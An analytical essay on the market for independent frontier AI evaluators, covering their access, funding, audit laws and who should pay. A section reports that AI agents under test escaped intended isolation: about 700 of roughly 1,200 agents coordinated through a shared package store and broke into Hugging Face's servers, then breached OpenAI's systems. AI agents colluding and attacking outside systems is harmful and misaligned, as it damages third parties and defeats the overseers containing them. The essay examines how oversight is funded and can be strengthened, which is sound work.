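Even with fair rules, evaluators need someone to hire or fund them. No American frontier law yet requires developers to pay for outside evaluations, since the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. For now, evaluators depend on donations, voluntary agreements with developers and, in a few countries, government budgets.

### Who evaluates frontier models now

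*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated in January that specialised evaluators and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Many of the paper's authors work for evaluators or for groups that promote audits, so they have an interest in the market growing, but they also have first-hand knowledge of it.

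Most evaluators specialise. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Transluce studies what happens inside models, and FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards. A developer that wanted all the main risks covered would have to hire several.

General business firms have started to enter the market. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially, and a company of Accenture's size can easily meet those conditions. But the AI Evaluator Forum's letter also rules out other significant business with developers. Accenture would probably fail that test, because it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies.

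Some developers get far more outside scrutiny than others. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Google DeepMind used them but rarely named them. Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

Some evaluators charge developers, and others rely on donors. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from developers. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as elizabethbarnes, that METR must compete with developers for staff, so it can't be run cheaply.

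Donations can be large. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress but doesn't audit developers, lists a $22.7 million grant from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. An organisation with a donor like that can turn down developers' money, though it may struggle if the donor loses interest.

### What evaluators can see

Brundage and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts to a model and read the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights. An evaluator may also need what the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, internal documents and versions of the model that don't refuse requests.

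In January, most evaluators had only the access any customer had. They rarely got an unreleased model more than a few weeks before launch, and some got it only days before. Developers sometimes updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless.

Access then improved quickly for a few evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. In June, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post.

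Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

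Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. No law requires OpenAI to keep that promise or to continue after the pilots end.

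The first three columns below condense the comparison that Brundage and colleagues made in January. The last adds what has changed since.

| | January 2026 | The paper's goal | By December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Mostly the same as the public's | Similar to that of a developer's trusted engineers | Close to the goal for METR at Anthropic; narrower pilots at OpenAI |
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard public reports, with reasons for redactions | Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its OpenAI work |
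| Timing | One-off tests | Continuous monitoring | Stays of six weeks to four months at OpenAI |
| Subject | Mostly what models can do | The whole company | METR's risk report assessed companies instead of single models |
| Developers taking part | A few volunteers | All frontier developers | Six companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill | Access and income are safe whatever the findings | Little change, because access is still voluntary |

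### The METR inquiry at OpenAI

A METR inquiry in the summer of 2026 illustrates this dependence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack.

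METR accepted no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the model doing this work came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

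The inquiry probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000, but a small evaluator paying the normal price could hardly have afforded it. An auditor who compares documents with a published framework needs almost no computing power.

OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered. The scope left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps, it twice invited them back and gave them more data.

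In a footnote, METR discloses that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says this concern affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR had taken no money from OpenAI but still felt pressure because it needed companies to give it access again.

Evaluators also need a developer's staff to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that OpenAI had blamed how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes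 OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, an evaluator with good formal access could learn less, because it can't ask for a document that nobody has told it about. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots have sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes.

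### How many evaluators can the buyers support?

A law that requires evaluations creates customers, and the list of developers it binds sets their number. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many evaluators those customers could support:

evaluators = (buyers × yearly price) ÷ yearly cost of running one evaluator

This illustration uses invented figures. A compliance audit costs $500,000 a year, and a team of eight auditors costs $2 million a year to run. Model testing costs each developer $4.5 million a year, for three rounds at $1.5 million each. A technical evaluator with 30 staff spends $12 million a year, including computing.

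| Developers that must buy | Compliance auditors supported | Technical evaluators supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 11.25 |

Current state laws bind perhaps four to ten developers, so the first two rows are the realistic ones. With four buyers, a single compliance auditor would serve the whole market and get a quarter of its income from each client. Even with ten, fewer than four technical evaluators would share the work on biology, cyberattacks, deception and loss of control. Developers would have little choice within each specialty, and losing one client could force an evaluator to lay off staff.

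The formula is less reliable for large accounting firms because, unlike specialists that test only frontier models, they have thousands of other clients and can keep a small AI team through a bad year.

Legislators could create more buyers for outside evaluation by lowering the compute threshold or extending the law to modifiers. If 300 modifiers each bought a $20,000 audit every year, they would spend $6 million a year, enough to fund three more of the compliance teams in the illustration. But $20,000 would pay for only a few days of expert time, so the extra demand would support many quick checks and do little for evaluators that test the most dangerous models.

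Businesses may also fail to buy the audits that a law requires. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools, and employers must publish a summary. The main calculation is easy. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits, fewer than 5%. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so someone reading an employer's website can't tell whether a missing audit is illegal.

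In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its law on hiring tools. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received just two complaints about hiring tools in two years.

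This law still helped firms such as Holistic AI grow, but demand was probably far smaller than one would expect from the number of employers in New York. Frontier developers are fewer and easier to find, and those in the top tier must register in New York and file disclosure statements in Illinois. The number of buyers should therefore be much closer to the number of developers the law covers, although a company near the compute threshold could still claim to be below it.

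### What the audit covers decides who can sell it

Checking documents and testing models require different people. Europe already has experience with a large market for document checks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The first reports came out in late 2024.

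Large accounting firms did most of those audits. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X. Holistic AI, a specialist in checking algorithms, audited Wikipedia.

Large accounting firms have an advantage in auditing huge platforms because the European Commission's rules require "reasonable assurance", a standard that accountants use every day, and the audits take a lot of staff. But size can also be a disadvantage. A firm can't audit a platform if it sold that platform related consulting services in the previous 12 months, and a firm with a big consulting business will have more such conflicts.

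The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance check, so accounting and consulting firms will probably win many of the contracts once they hire some AI safety specialists. California will also exempt licensed accountants from some of the rules for registered auditors. METR, Apollo or SecureBio would be far better suited to the model tests in the Massachusetts bill.

Legislators may unintentionally decide which kind of evaluator grows. If a law requires only a document check, accounting firms get a dependable income while technical evaluators still rely on donors and volunteers. A developer that has passed its official audit may also see less reason to pay for a difficult test that nobody requires.

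Brundage and colleagues would combine the two kinds of work. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was an early example. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information and assesses the whole company. The fourth would rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody can yet do audits at the third or fourth level.

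One good reason to examine the whole company is that a developer might protect its public chatbot very well while its researchers use a more capable internal model with few restrictions. An evaluator hired to test the chatbot could write an accurate, favourable report from which readers would learn little about the company's main risk. A law that required tests only of released models would create a market for such reports.

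The FRONTIER Act would allow subcontracting, which could bring specialists some of the income from compliance work. However, the lead firm would control the relationship with the developer and could bargain down the specialists' share.

### When the duties start

An evaluator can't hire thirty experts in the month a law takes effect. Apollo's pilot gives an idea of the numbers. Its team of six is about a third of the staff it had in January. Suppose that ten developers each needed four such teams, one for each main type of risk, for four months a year. If every evaluation began on the same day, the teams would need

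10 × 4 × 6 = 240 people

That could be most of the people in the field. If legislators spread the start dates evenly over the year, each team could evaluate three developers in turn, and 80 people would be enough.

The White House accord requires all six companies to hire auditors by 31 December, and Stan reports that they have set dates in January for control standards. The auditors could therefore sign contracts before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they may have to check.

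Illinois gives the market more time. Its 2028 start date is already law, so a firm can hire and train people in 2027 with some confidence that it will have customers. California's auditor registry offers less certainty because it doesn't come with an audit requirement.

The FRONTIER Act's IVO duty would start one year after the first IVO is licensed, so it would not take effect before developers had an IVO to hire. But if no second IVO qualified in that year, the first could charge almost any price and might not have the capacity to serve every developer.

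Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could soon provide broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance, partly by recruiting from related fields. But longer lead times will not solve every problem. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A team trained in 2026 may therefore need new tests by 2028.

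### Europe's excuse for a missing evaluator

The EU's Code of Practice currently comes closest to requiring outside model evaluation. It's voluntary, but signing helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. Many developers have signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not as of January, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Signatories to the Code agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. According to CSIS, a developer is exempt if the model is similar to an existing one that is considered safe enough, or if the developer can't find adequate experts. Industry argued that even with these exceptions, the requirement went further than the AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

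The first exception reduces repeat business. Suppose a developer releases six models in a year, and four of them are minor updates of a model that has already passed a full assessment. It might need two outside evaluations instead of six. This is mostly sensible, because evaluators are scarce and shouldn't spend their time on near-copies. But the developer first judges whether a new model is similar enough to qualify, and it saves money and time if it decides that the model is.

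The second exception reduces demand when evaluators are hardest to find. If developers needed ten evaluations and the market could supply only four, a strict duty would make developers compete for those four. Prices would rise, giving evaluators the money and a reason to expand. Under the Code, six developers could be excused instead. Evaluators would then earn only enough for four evaluations, and the shortage could easily continue the next year.

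A strict duty might force a developer to delay a harmless model or hire an incompetent evaluator. The Code also limits the excuse of not finding an evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call. If it finds nobody, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Regulators could keep the exception and still help the market grow by requiring an excused developer to pay what the evaluation would have cost into a fund for training evaluators. The developer would then save no money by doing a poor search for an evaluator.

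### Who should pay?

Most of the audit laws and bills make the developer pay an evaluator it has chosen. This is simple, costs taxpayers nothing and lets spending grow with the number of developers, but it can make evaluators reluctant to criticize the companies that pay them, a problem well known from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but the hope of being hired again next year can influence an auditor just as much.

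Developers could instead pay into a pool, and an independent body could choose and pay the evaluators. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where factories used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this system for a random selection of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

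Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of the pool alone is unknown. Measuring smoke is far easier than measuring whether an AI model deceives people, and second measurements would settle fewer disputes about AI. Still, the experiment provides much stronger evidence than anyone has for frontier AI.

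A pool needn't be expensive. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue $500,000 a year, the price of one compliance audit in the earlier illustration. A developer with $50 billion would pay $50 million, more than all ten developers would spend on model tests in that illustration. Deciding who controls the money is harder, because if the developers' own trade body ran the pool, evaluators would still depend on the industry as a group.

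The state could also pay for evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also supports METR, has shown that a government can build a large technical team. Public evaluators don't have to please clients, but most governments struggle to match the salaries AI companies offer, and a new minister can cut the budget or tell the evaluators to study something else. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public supervision.

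The paper also considers having insurers pay for evaluations, since they would lose money if an evaluator missed a serious risk. This is attractive in theory, but some insurers currently don't cover harm caused by AI at all. The paper recommends more research and doesn't endorse any way of paying evaluators.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer being evaluated | Simple, and grows with the number of developers | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
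| A pool funded by developers | One developer can't reward or punish an evaluator through its fee | Someone has to run the pool fairly |
| The state | No client to please | Low salaries and changing budgets |
| Donors | Evaluators can refuse developers' money | A few donors have great influence |

Changing who pays would remove only one source of pressure. METR already refuses developers' money, but in the OpenAI inquiry it still worried about being invited back. To remove that pressure, a law would have to give evaluators a right of access and stop developers from choosing their evaluators. The Massachusetts bill would give evaluators that right but still let developers choose them. A law could do both by guaranteeing access and having a public pool assign evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat.
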